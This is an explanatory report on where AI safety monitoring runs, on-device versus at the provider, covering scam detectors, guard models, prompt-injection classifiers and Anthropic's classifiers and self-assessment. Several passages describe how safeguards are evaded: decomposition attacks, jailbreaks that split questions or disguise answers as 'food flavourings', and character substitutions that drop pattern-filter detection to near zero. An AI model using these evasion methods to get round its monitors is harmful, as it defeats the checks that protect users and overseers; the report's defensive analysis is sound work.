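# On-device and provider-side safety monitoring of AI: what each can see and what each costs

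## What is safety monitoring, and where can it run?

Safety monitoring of AI means inspecting what people ask AI models to do, and what the models write or do in reply, to catch and stop harmful use. The companies that serve large models do it, as do cloud companies that host other firms' models, businesses that build products on these models, and some of the software on people's own phones and laptops. Most of the inspection is automatic because of the volume. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the detectors for its Claude models have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

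Where a detector runs affects who can read the conversation, who can turn the detector off, and whether anyone can link suspicious accounts. On-device monitoring runs on the user's own phone, computer or server and does not need to send the content elsewhere. Provider-side monitoring runs at the company that serves the model and examines the traffic passing through its systems. In some newer arrangements that mix the two, the customer keeps the records and the provider's software examines them.

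"Monitoring" also has wider uses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts the monitoring of released AI systems into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works to its effects on society. Only one, security monitoring, covers attacks and misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines monitoring more narrowly, as detecting a threat actor who is trying to access dangerous capabilities and responding to prevent severe harm.

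Monitoring supplements a model's own training to refuse harmful requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls that training brittle, since researchers have found many ways around it, and treats the external monitor as a second layer of defence. Developers increasingly combine several such layers, filtering both inputs and outputs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

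### Misuse and prompt injection

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant connected to their mailbox to write five hundred fake bank notices. This is misuse, because the user wants the harm and the detector is there to stop them. A cautious user may split the job into requests that each look innocent, which Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack.

Suppose the same person asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contains hidden text ordering the assistant to forward a password-reset link to a stranger. This is prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model by slipping instructions into the conversation, and compares the technique to a phishing email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks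 increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude commands to ignore earlier orders. Ordinary scams aimed at the user belong in the same category as prompt injection.

A user who is misusing an AI system is the attacker and has good reason to disable the detector, avoid it or disguise their activity, whereas a user targeted by prompt injection or a scam is the victim and wants the detector to work. This difference matters to every comparison that follows. For example, if the detector runs on the user's own laptop, the attacker controls it in cases of misuse, but the person it protects controls it in cases of prompt injection and scams.

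A detector built for one job can also fail at the other for technical reasons. Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that run in a loop, reading messages and calling tools such as email or a browser) and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injection attacks. Monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99 on injection attacks and 0.95 on decomposition attacks.

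Some cases fall into both categories. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen a business customer's credentials. The person typing is then an adversary, while the company that owns the account is a victim and would want to know about the misuse.

### How a detector decides

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor in terms of which part of the conversation it reads, how often it reads, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. The scoring is often done by a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that classifies prompts, responses or tool outputs as safe or unsafe. Guard models tend to cover only the harms they were built to detect, and the ones in the Oxford tests had no category for prompt injection.

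Two numbers describe how well a detector works: recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, for example, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI set their detector to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but deliberately difficult agent transcripts. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test.

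Because misuse is rare, even a detector with these figures can be wrong most of the times it flags a conversation. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector with 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate finds 930 of them but also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 55 is correct. Everyday traffic is easier to classify than the test material and would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Still, the rarity of misuse is why providers worry so much about the false-positive rate, and why a first detector often passes its flags to a second, more thorough one.

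### One request, from keyboard to answer

In the mailbox assistant example, a small software firm makes the assistant, which runs on a large provider's model, and the person uses it on a phone.

The request begins as text on the device, where software can read it before it is encrypted. The software can also read things that may never leave the device, such as other apps, files and the rest of the mail. It covers only the people who use that device, over as many sessions as the device stores. The owner, or the employer on a work laptop, controls the software within limits set by the maker of the operating system. When an outside party chooses the list or classifier against which the device checks content, the practice is called client-side scanning, which has long been disputed. In *When to choose client-side AI*, Google's advice to web developers, Nalpas, Baheux and Klepper (2024) note that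 local processing keeps sensitive data on the device and is compatible with end-to-end encryption, but that the models are inherently smaller than those on servers.

Sometimes the AI model itself runs on the user's device. The review *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that no data then has to leave the device, but the model's provider has no control over what else runs there, and malware or anyone with access can easily disable local logging. Anyone can run a model this way if it is open-weight, meaning that its parameters can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. A person who runs one at home bypasses all the monitoring points described below.

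In our example, the text next goes to the application developer's server, where the software firm adds its own instructions before passing the request along. The firm can read everything its users send through the app, but it cannot see what they do elsewhere. It also knows who its users are. The provider often does not, because it may see the firm as a single customer even when thousands of people use the app. Anthropic therefore advises developers to require sign-up, to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders, and to attach a user ID to each request so that Anthropic can pinpoint a violation. The ID should be hashed, meaning scrambled into a code that does not show the name. If the user types directly into a provider's own app, this stage and the provider's are the same.

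The next stop may be a cloud host. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, among others, in its own Azure data centres, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts or answers. Because Microsoft serves the model, its checks are provider-side monitoring. It filters prompts and answers as the model works, looks for recurring signs of abuse, and may select a sample of a suspicious customer's traffic for review, first by other AI models and if necessary by employees. It stores prompts awaiting human review separately for each customer. Customers with special approval can opt out of the storage and the human review, though automated review may continue. The model developer's rules can still apply to customers who use a cloud host. For example, a data-retention policy that Anthropic introduced on June 9, 2026 also applied to organisations using Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, even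 if their agreements had previously exempted them from retention.

A detector on the provider's servers can read the traffic of every customer who connects there. Unlike a text filter, it can also read the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing each token. Alfano and colleagues distinguish a text monitor, which is a second language model reading the conversation, from an activation probe, a very small classifier attached to the first model's internals. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and gives a score at every token, so it can raise a flag in the middle of a sentence. A probe has to run where the model runs, because software on a phone has no access to the activations of a model in a data centre.

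The provider may keep a record after the answer has gone back to the phone. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of its API for up to 30 days. The API is the interface that other firms' software uses to call OpenAI's models, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. An analyst can use stored logs to compare sessions from different days or different accounts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal behaviour across an account that is too subtle to notice in any single exchange.

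Many businesses do not want such logs to exist. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider discards prompts and responses after processing the request. Real-time detectors still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction alone, while some serious risks appear only across several. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

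Providers and customers can negotiate who holds the logs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced designs in which the logs can stay in cloud storage under the customer's control while the provider's automated systems look for patterns. A related technique, confidential computing, processes data in hardware-isolated memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

The developers, hosts and providers on this route each have only partial information, according to earlier research cited by Rao and colleagues. Rao and colleagues also list fragmented logs as a separate obstacle.

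| Monitoring point | What it can see | Whose activity | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Text before encryption; local files and apps | One user, or those who share the device | Device owner or employer, within limits set by the system's maker |
| Application developer's server | Prompts and answers in one app; user accounts | All users of that app | Application developer |
| Cloud host | Prompts and answers sent to the models it hosts | All customers of the hosted service | Cloud company |
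| Provider's servers | Prompts, answers and the model's activations | All customers who connect directly | Model provider |
| Stored logs | Whatever the holder has kept, for as long as it is kept | One customer or many, depending on the holder | Provider, host or customer |

### Blocking, flagging and reporting

A detector's alarm can lead to different actions. Blocking happens during the exchange. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude away from writing spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases can stop the response.

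The time available to block an attack depends on the type of attack. Pramod and colleagues counted the messages between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages in decomposition attacks and two in prompt injections. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is accurate but too late, because nobody can get the data back.

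Flagging for later review suits harm that builds up slowly or needs human judgment. The reviewer may be another model, an employee of the provider or host, or, in Anthropic's design for business customers, the customer's own security staff. The review usually leads to a warning, restriction or ban on the account rather than action on a single message.

A provider can report what monitoring finds to an outside body. In the United States, online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, but they don't have to look for it (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). For other threats, the law lets a company alert the authorities when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't clearly require it to. The case for wider reporting is that a ban doesn't stop a user from moving to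 another company's model.

These responses can occur separately. A filter on a phone might block a scam message and alert only the phone's owner, while a log review can lead to a police report about a conversation that no one interrupted.

### Four measures for comparing arrangements

Detection and coverage are the first things to consider. Detection is how much of the harm a detector catches and at what false-positive rate, and coverage is how much of the relevant activity passes through it. Even an excellent detector on a provider's servers can't catch harm in the conversations of someone running an open-weight model at home, because those conversations never reach the servers.

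Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone to switch the detector off, alter it, or study it at leisure until they find a way past it. This depends on who the attacker is, so the distinction between misuse and prompt injection matters most here.

Cross-account detection means finding misuse by linking activity across several sessions, accounts or customers. It requires a person or automated system that can compare that activity.

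Privacy depends on who besides the user can read the content, how long it stays readable, and what others can infer from the surrounding records. Removing names does not guarantee privacy. Rao and colleagues relay a warning that even when an AI agent's identifier reveals nothing about the user, timestamps and details of the agent's activities could help a third party identify them.

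## What can a detector on the user's device catch?

A detector on a phone or laptop shares memory, processing power and battery with everything else running on the device. The models that classify text best need more of each than most phones have available, so developers have to shrink them first.

### Fitting a guard model on a phone

Developers have three main ways to shrink a model and often combine them. Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Pruning means removing the parts of a network that contribute least, then retraining the rest. Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which loses some precision. A model with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half a gigabyte at 4 bits.

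Meta used all three on a guard model it released in 2024. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, cut a model of roughly a billion parameters from 16 layers to 12, trained it on the outputs of Meta's eight-billion-parameter guard, and stored its weights in 4 bits. They also cut the output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20, because a guard only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name a category of harm. The resulting model took up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of its original size. On an ordinary Android phone's processor, it took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote at least 30 tokens a second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the delay comes before the first token, while the model is reading the conversation.

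Compression did little damage. On Meta's own English test, the compressed model scored 0.904 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The uncompressed version scored 0.899 and the eight-billion-parameter guard 0.939. The larger guard's advantage was greater on false alarms. It wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless items, while the compressed model wrongly flagged 8.4%. For a developer putting a guard on a phone, starting from a small model is therefore a bigger concern than quantisation, and its main effect is likely to be more false alarms.

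That is a drawback on a personal phone, where nearly every message is harmless. *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, a profile published by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes how its anti-scam staff have to balance two risks. Too many false positives make people stop trusting the system, and too much caution in flagging lets real scams through.

Some on-device models are now much larger than Meta's guard. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Google's Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on desktop computers that meet its requirements, without asking the user. A phone has less room, and it can save battery by running the larger model only when a check that uses less power has found something suspicious.

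### Scams and nude images

Singapore's government and Google have built a scam detector on this principle. Scams have cost people in Singapore more than S$4 billion since 2019, and many take place in encrypted chats. Existing cloud scanning misses encrypted messages (Siew, 2026, *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*). In October 2026, *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and GovTech were moving detection onto the phone, using lightweight versions of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. A test version of an Android app, AntiScam Pango, followed on November 4.

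Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* describes how the two stages work. A light program checks incoming messages for warning signs. If it finds one, a specialised Gemma model analyses a longer stretch of the conversation for manipulation, such as impersonation or an unusual request. For example, a fake recruiter might chat pleasantly with someone for days and then ask for a "processing fee" to complete the hiring. A filter that looks for suspicious links or keywords would pass the early messages because each is harmless on its own. The Gemma model is meant to recognise the progression, although it was still unclear in October how far a scam would have to go before the phone gave a warning. The design is also limited because Gemma only analyses conversations in which the light program has found a warning sign.

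When Pango suspects a scam, it shows an alert and gives its reasons. According to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), the app does not block or delete anything, so the user decides what to do. Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* lists two exceptions to the rule that everything stays on the device. If the user reports a message, the app shows what it will submit, then sends the message and the sender's number or handle for review. If the user switches on analytics, which are off by default, the app sends aggregated information about scam patterns without the text of any message. Radar Digital says the app may also transmit technical data it needs to operate.

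There is little evidence on how well Pango works. The Thai news site Posttoday (2026) reports that it is 89% accurate, but doesn't name the test set or give a false-positive rate. Without these, the figure means little, because if one message in a hundred were a scam, an app that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate.

Meta (2026) describes a similar detector for WhatsApp, called Scam Alert, which it began testing on a limited basis in August 2026. Once the user turns the feature on, the phone downloads a classifier that Meta trained on patterns in conversations that users reported. The classifier checks incoming messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. If it flags a message, the chat shows a warning only to the user, who can then block the sender, report them or carry on talking.

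WhatsApp sends no message content to Meta unless the user chooses to share it. It does send counts of how many warnings the phone has shown and how often users responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. Meta receives these counts only as totals over many people, with random noise added so that nobody can work out any one person's contribution.

These totals are Meta's main gauge of whether the detector works, but they leave out the scams it misses, which produce no warning and no response. Meta can learn of some misses from people who spot a scam unaided and report it, but not from people who never realise it is a scam. The count of false alarms is also uncertain. A user who thinks a warning is wrong can mark the chat as trusted, which removes the warning and stops WhatsApp from flagging that chat again. Someone who already trusts a scammer may well do the same, and the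 two look identical in the totals.

Google has been running scam detection on Android for longer, with separate features for texts and calls. The text feature is on by default in Google Messages and checks conversations with people outside the user's contacts. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* states that all of the text feature's processing stays on the device. If the user reports a conversation, the sender's details and recent messages go to Google and the phone carriers. The Stack reports that Google uses messages flagged by users to refine its models and may also briefly process unencrypted messages to detect spam. Google's statement about on-device processing therefore applies to the scam detector but not to every check on the same messages.

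The call version checks calls for the patterns of a phone scam and warns the user during the conversation. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the feature is off by default and runs on Gemini Nano, Google's small model for phones, on the Pixel 9 and later, while older phones use other on-device models. The phone doesn't store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere. This is good for privacy, but it also means nobody can check afterwards whether a warning was right. Google's public evidence includes individual stories, such as one in *Staying One Step Ahead* about a man called Majik, who hangs up after a warning, opens his bank's app and finds that the fraudulent charge the caller had described does not exist.

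Chrome has two checks of this kind. One examines notifications from websites on Android. Google's *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* explains that when the on-device model flags a notification, the user can unsubscribe from the site, view the blocked content, or allow future notifications. The other examines web pages as they open for fake technical-support warnings, such as a countdown clock beside a phone number. If it finds one, the browser shows a red warning, which the user can ignore. This second check runs partly on the device and partly on Google's servers, although TechRound presents it as keeping private data off those servers. Google's *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (2025) explains that Gemini Nano extracts signals on the device, such as the page's purpose, and Chrome then sends them to Google's Safe Browsing service for the final verdict.

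Apple's Communication Safety uses an on-device model to check photos and videos for nudity in Messages and several other places on a child's iPhone. If it finds any, the phone blurs the picture, warns the child and offers ways to get help, including messaging a trusted adult. Apple says it receives neither the image nor any sign that the phone detected nudity. By contrast, Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check photos for known abuse material could have led to reports about the phone's owner.

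Nearly all of these systems advise the user and leave the decision to them. This makes sense when the user is the intended victim and the detector makes mistakes, because a wrong warning only briefly distracts the user, while a wrong block could make someone lose a real job offer. Google's Play Protect is an exception in Singapore, where it stops people from installing potentially malicious apps that ask for sensitive permissions. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, reports that by August 2026 it had blocked 3.34 million installation attempts on 774,000 devices. These figures don't measure how much fraud was prevented, and they include any harmless apps blocked by mistake.

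### Prompt injection on the user's own machine

When an AI agent reads a web page or an email, software on the same machine can check the text for hidden instructions before the model sees it. A classifier for this can be far smaller than a general guard model because it looks for only one thing. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 (2025) comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, the larger version caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's English test and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The smaller version was almost five times as fast. Both read at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application must split longer documents and check each piece.

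Detectors often do worse on other material than on their developer's own test. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tried a similar small classifier from ProtectAI on a public set of injected documents. It caught 36% of them, with no false alarms. In the same study, two open-source sets of detection rules, Rebuff and Vigil, flagged none of the attacks.

The main subject of that study is a set of local checks that use no second model. Khan and colleagues at Intel designed them for businesses that rent a model and cannot retrain it. The checks are about 200 lines of Python that run alongside the application and make no network calls. The program first compares the user's request and any accompanying document with a list of text patterns and assigns a risk score from 0 to 4. Depending on which patterns match, it adds safety guidance to the model's instructions. It then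 wraps untrusted documents in tags and tells the model to treat their contents as data, a technique called spotlighting. Finally, if the risk score is high and the model's reply resembles step-by-step instructions, the program replaces the reply with a refusal.

The researchers tested six models on 225 attack prompts, which included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to persuade a model to ignore its safety training), harmful tasks for agents, and injected documents. The table shows the percentage of these prompts on which each model did something unsafe.

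| Model | No protection | Spotlighting only | All the local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |

The full set of checks made a statistically significant difference only for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the two models that behaved worst without protection. Khan and colleagues ran each combination once and made eighteen such comparisons, so one of them could easily have come out significant by chance. Weak models may gain the most from outside help, but these results alone do not establish that.

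The pattern matching seems to have contributed almost nothing. It flagged 38.7% of the attacks and 5.3% of the harmless prompts, but the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. The benefit came from the added instructions and from spotlighting, which on its own stopped every injection that would otherwise have succeeded on any of the six models. Spotlighting adds only a few words to the prompt and protects the model without having to detect an attack. The test was easy, though, because the models had to summarise a customer's message in one sentence and the injected texts came from a fixed public collection. A real attacker could keep rewording an injection until it worked.

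The patterns were also easy to evade. When the researchers replaced letters with digits, swapped in look-alike characters or inserted an invisible space, the share of attacks flagged fell from 38.7% to 0.4%. Converting the disguised text back to plain text before matching raised the share to 45.8% without adding false alarms, but did not make the models measurably safer. On disguised text, ProtectAI's classifier flagged more attacks, but also flagged between 29% and 53% of harmless prompts.

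Evading the patterns could even help an attacker. When nothing matched, the program sent the model a message saying that it had found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. On attacks disguised with digits, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful agent tasks with this message and none without any protection. MAI Code 1.1 Flash completed 28% and 12%. Each model had only 25 such tasks, so 16% is four tasks, but the likely explanation is simple: the model treated the lack of a match as permission. Rewording the message so that it no longer implied safety lowered the rates to 0% and 8%, but it also made all four models in that comparison refuse more harmless tasks. Anyone who puts a weak detector in front of a capable model should make sure the model doesn't treat unflagged requests as approved.

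### What the device sees and what it lacks

The strongest argument for local detection is that the device has information no message server holds. A detector on the device can read a chat after decryption, listen to a call, and detect combinations of events that matter only together. *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google is adding protection for banking details while a user is sharing their screen. A server that carries only the chat could not detect the banking app or the screen sharing. Chrome's page check also benefits from running on the device, because some scam sites show an innocent page to the automated crawlers that search for them and the real one to visitors. A model in the browser can check the page the visitor is shown.

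With AI agents, the division between what the provider and the device can see is less clear. The provider's server sees every command its model asks for, because the model writes the command. Software on the laptop can see which files the command changed, what appeared on the screen, and whether the user stepped in. It can also hold a command until the user approves it. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged actions caught injections far better. A local check on actions may therefore be more useful than a local scan of the text, provided that a model small enough for a laptop can judge actions well.

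A detector on the user's device cannot see what happens to other people, as Singapore's two anti-scam apps illustrate. ScamShield, the established app, blocks calls and filters text messages from numbers that people have already reported. It can stop a known scammer before a conversation starts, but not one whose number nobody has reported. Pango reads the message itself, so it can warn about an unreported number, but it cannot detect that the same sender contacted a thousand other people that morning. Pango's help pages describe it as experimental and recommend ScamShield for most people. *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026) reports that GovTech will explore combining the two apps.

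### Devices and conversations outside its reach

A detector protects only the devices that can run it. Pango needs Android 12 and at least six gigabytes of memory, according to Radar Digital, and its makers recommend eight. Google offers call scam detection on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. It brought the feature to India in November 2025, but only for Pixels. Lacsina reports in *Google ramps up AI scam protection in India* that more than 95% of smartphones there run Android but that premium models are a small part of the market. People with cheap phones are just as exposed to scams but currently get the least protection from these detectors.

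The operating system also limits what a detector can see. Pango is not part of WhatsApp or Telegram, so it relies on an Android function that lets an app read notifications as they arrive. According to Pango's help pages, it sees only the preview text of new messages and cannot open the chat. It may miss messages that trigger no notification, such as those in a muted conversation, and it presumably misses the user's own replies. Pango says there is no iPhone version because Apple's system has no similar feature for reading notification text.

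Even on a suitable phone, detectors don't cover every scam. Pango initially recognises mainly scams written in English. WhatsApp's Scam Alert and the detector in Google Messages check only messages from people outside the user's contacts, which reduces false alarms and avoids scanning chats with family and friends. But they would not check a message from a friend's hijacked account, or from a scammer whose number the victim has saved.

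A detector on the device protects only people who have it turned on. Scam Alert and Google's call detection are off by default, and the people most likely to fall for a scam may be the least likely to look for the setting. Users can also turn any of these features off, which matters most when the user is the source of the harm. Nalpas (2024), in *Client-side AI to combat online toxicity*, a Google guide for web developers, shows how a small classifier in the browser can warn people about an abusive comment as they type it. The warning may persuade someone to rephrase, but a malicious user with some technical skill can disable the classifier, so Nalpas strongly recommends checking comments on the server as well.

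A detector also has to receive the content it is meant to check. WhatsApp's detector doesn't protect people on Telegram, and Chrome's page check doesn't cover a link that opens in another browser. An injection classifier works only if the agent's developer passes every web page, email and file through it. If the developer forgets one source, such as calendar invitations, an attacker can put an injection there.

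Updates to a detector on the device take effect more slowly than updates on a server, where the operator can replace the detector for everybody at once. Meta reduces the delay by having WhatsApp download the classifier separately, so a new version doesn't require an update to the whole app. Google and GovTech plan to keep retraining their model as scammers change tactics, but each phone benefits only after it downloads the retrained model. A model already on the device can recognise a new web page that uses an old trick as soon as the page loads, before any central list includes its address, but it may miss a new trick until the next download.

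## What can the provider's own monitoring catch?

A provider's data centres can run far larger detectors than a phone can, but running the best one on every exchange would still cost too much. Providers therefore check exchanges in stages. A check that needs little compute runs on everything, and a stronger classifier runs on whatever the first flags. Later, other software analyses the stored records, and people examine the most serious cases and decide whether to warn, ban or report someone.

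Anthropic has published measurements for several of these stages. Outsiders can't easily verify them because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, independent researchers have no access to the leading AI companies' monitoring systems.

### Why one check is not enough

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000, or 100 in total, is harmful. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 80 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need more than 8,300 hours to review one day's flags. Blocking every flagged conversation instead would stop the 80 harmful ones but also interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones.

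Suppose a stronger classifier then checks only the flagged conversations, and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, which people could review in about 90 hours. A real classifier would probably do worse, because the harmless conversations that trigger the first detector tend to be difficult to classify.

The second stage is also affordable. If running the stronger classifier on every conversation would raise the provider's computing costs by 50%, running it on 1% of them would raise costs by about 0.5%. But the stronger classifier never checks the 20 harmful conversations that the first detector missed. A provider can miss fewer by setting the first detector to flag more conversations, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

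### Checks during the conversation

In January 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and block harmful content. They mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

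Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic invited outsiders to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works for many harmful questions.

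Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble and answer it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". The first version checked questions and answers separately, and an answer about food flavourings looks harmless without the question.

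Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This cut human testers' successful attacks by more than half, but required 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added an activation probe that checks each exchange first. The probe needs almost no extra computing because Claude has already computed the activations it reads. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's to decide whether to block the exchange.

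| | First version | Two-stage successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless queries refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Result against attackers | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None |

The refusal figure for the successor comes from a month of real traffic on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results against attackers are not directly comparable, since one is a success rate and the other is a count of serious flaws found in about 1,700 hours of testing. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, lowering Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who gets through may get poor help. But the damage varied, and Anthropic expects attackers to find jailbreaks that do less.

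Hours of human testing are also becoming a weaker guide to security, because AI can now carry out attacks. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best human entries in its 2026 bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find flaws before attackers do, but attackers can also build one.

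A provider can respond to a flag by switching to another model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model answers, and the app tells the user. If the flag was a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, but a somewhat worse one. Developers who use the API don't get this automatic switch by default.

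### A check before an agent acts

Provider-side checks can also protect users from prompt injection. OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that handle continuing tasks, such as managing someone's mail. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers. The web pages it visits don't pass through the user's phone or laptop, so a detector on those devices can't check them for hidden instructions.

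OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts, along with rules that users can set. Pramod and colleagues found that injections succeed quickly and are easiest to spot in an agent's actions, so just before a dot acts is a good time to look for them.

The check became more important on December 2, 2026, when OpenAI began letting dots sign in to websites with users' saved passwords. The user must approve the login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. If it later reads a hidden instruction on that site, the login approval no longer protects the user. OpenAI says that for people who use the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password, so a hidden instruction should not be able to make the model reveal it. OpenAI also says its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but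 don't remove it.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Some checks can run after the model replies because they don't need to block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

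Self-assessment takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation. A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in its KV cache, so Claude can reuse them and write only a few more tokens. A separate classifier would have to read the conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the added computing at under 2% and says that users never see the assessments.

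Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure the share of actual harm Claude catches. If the stronger classifier found only half of the harmful conversations, Claude could be catching as few as 39% of them. Some of the false positives could also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

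Anthropic's training method makes the two kinds of classifier more likely to share blind spots. According to 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, first read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Anthropic trained Claude to imitate. In a second round, Anthropic rewarded Claude for labelling conversations correctly and for giving them priorities close to Mythos Preview's. Claude is therefore unlikely to learn about a kind of harm that Mythos Preview can't recognise.

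However, it can recognise harms that were missing from its training examples. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is probably because Claude can draw on its general knowledge of what fraud is, whereas a small probe learns only the categories in its training data. That would also explain why model size matters so much. In a test of four models, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, recall was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest.

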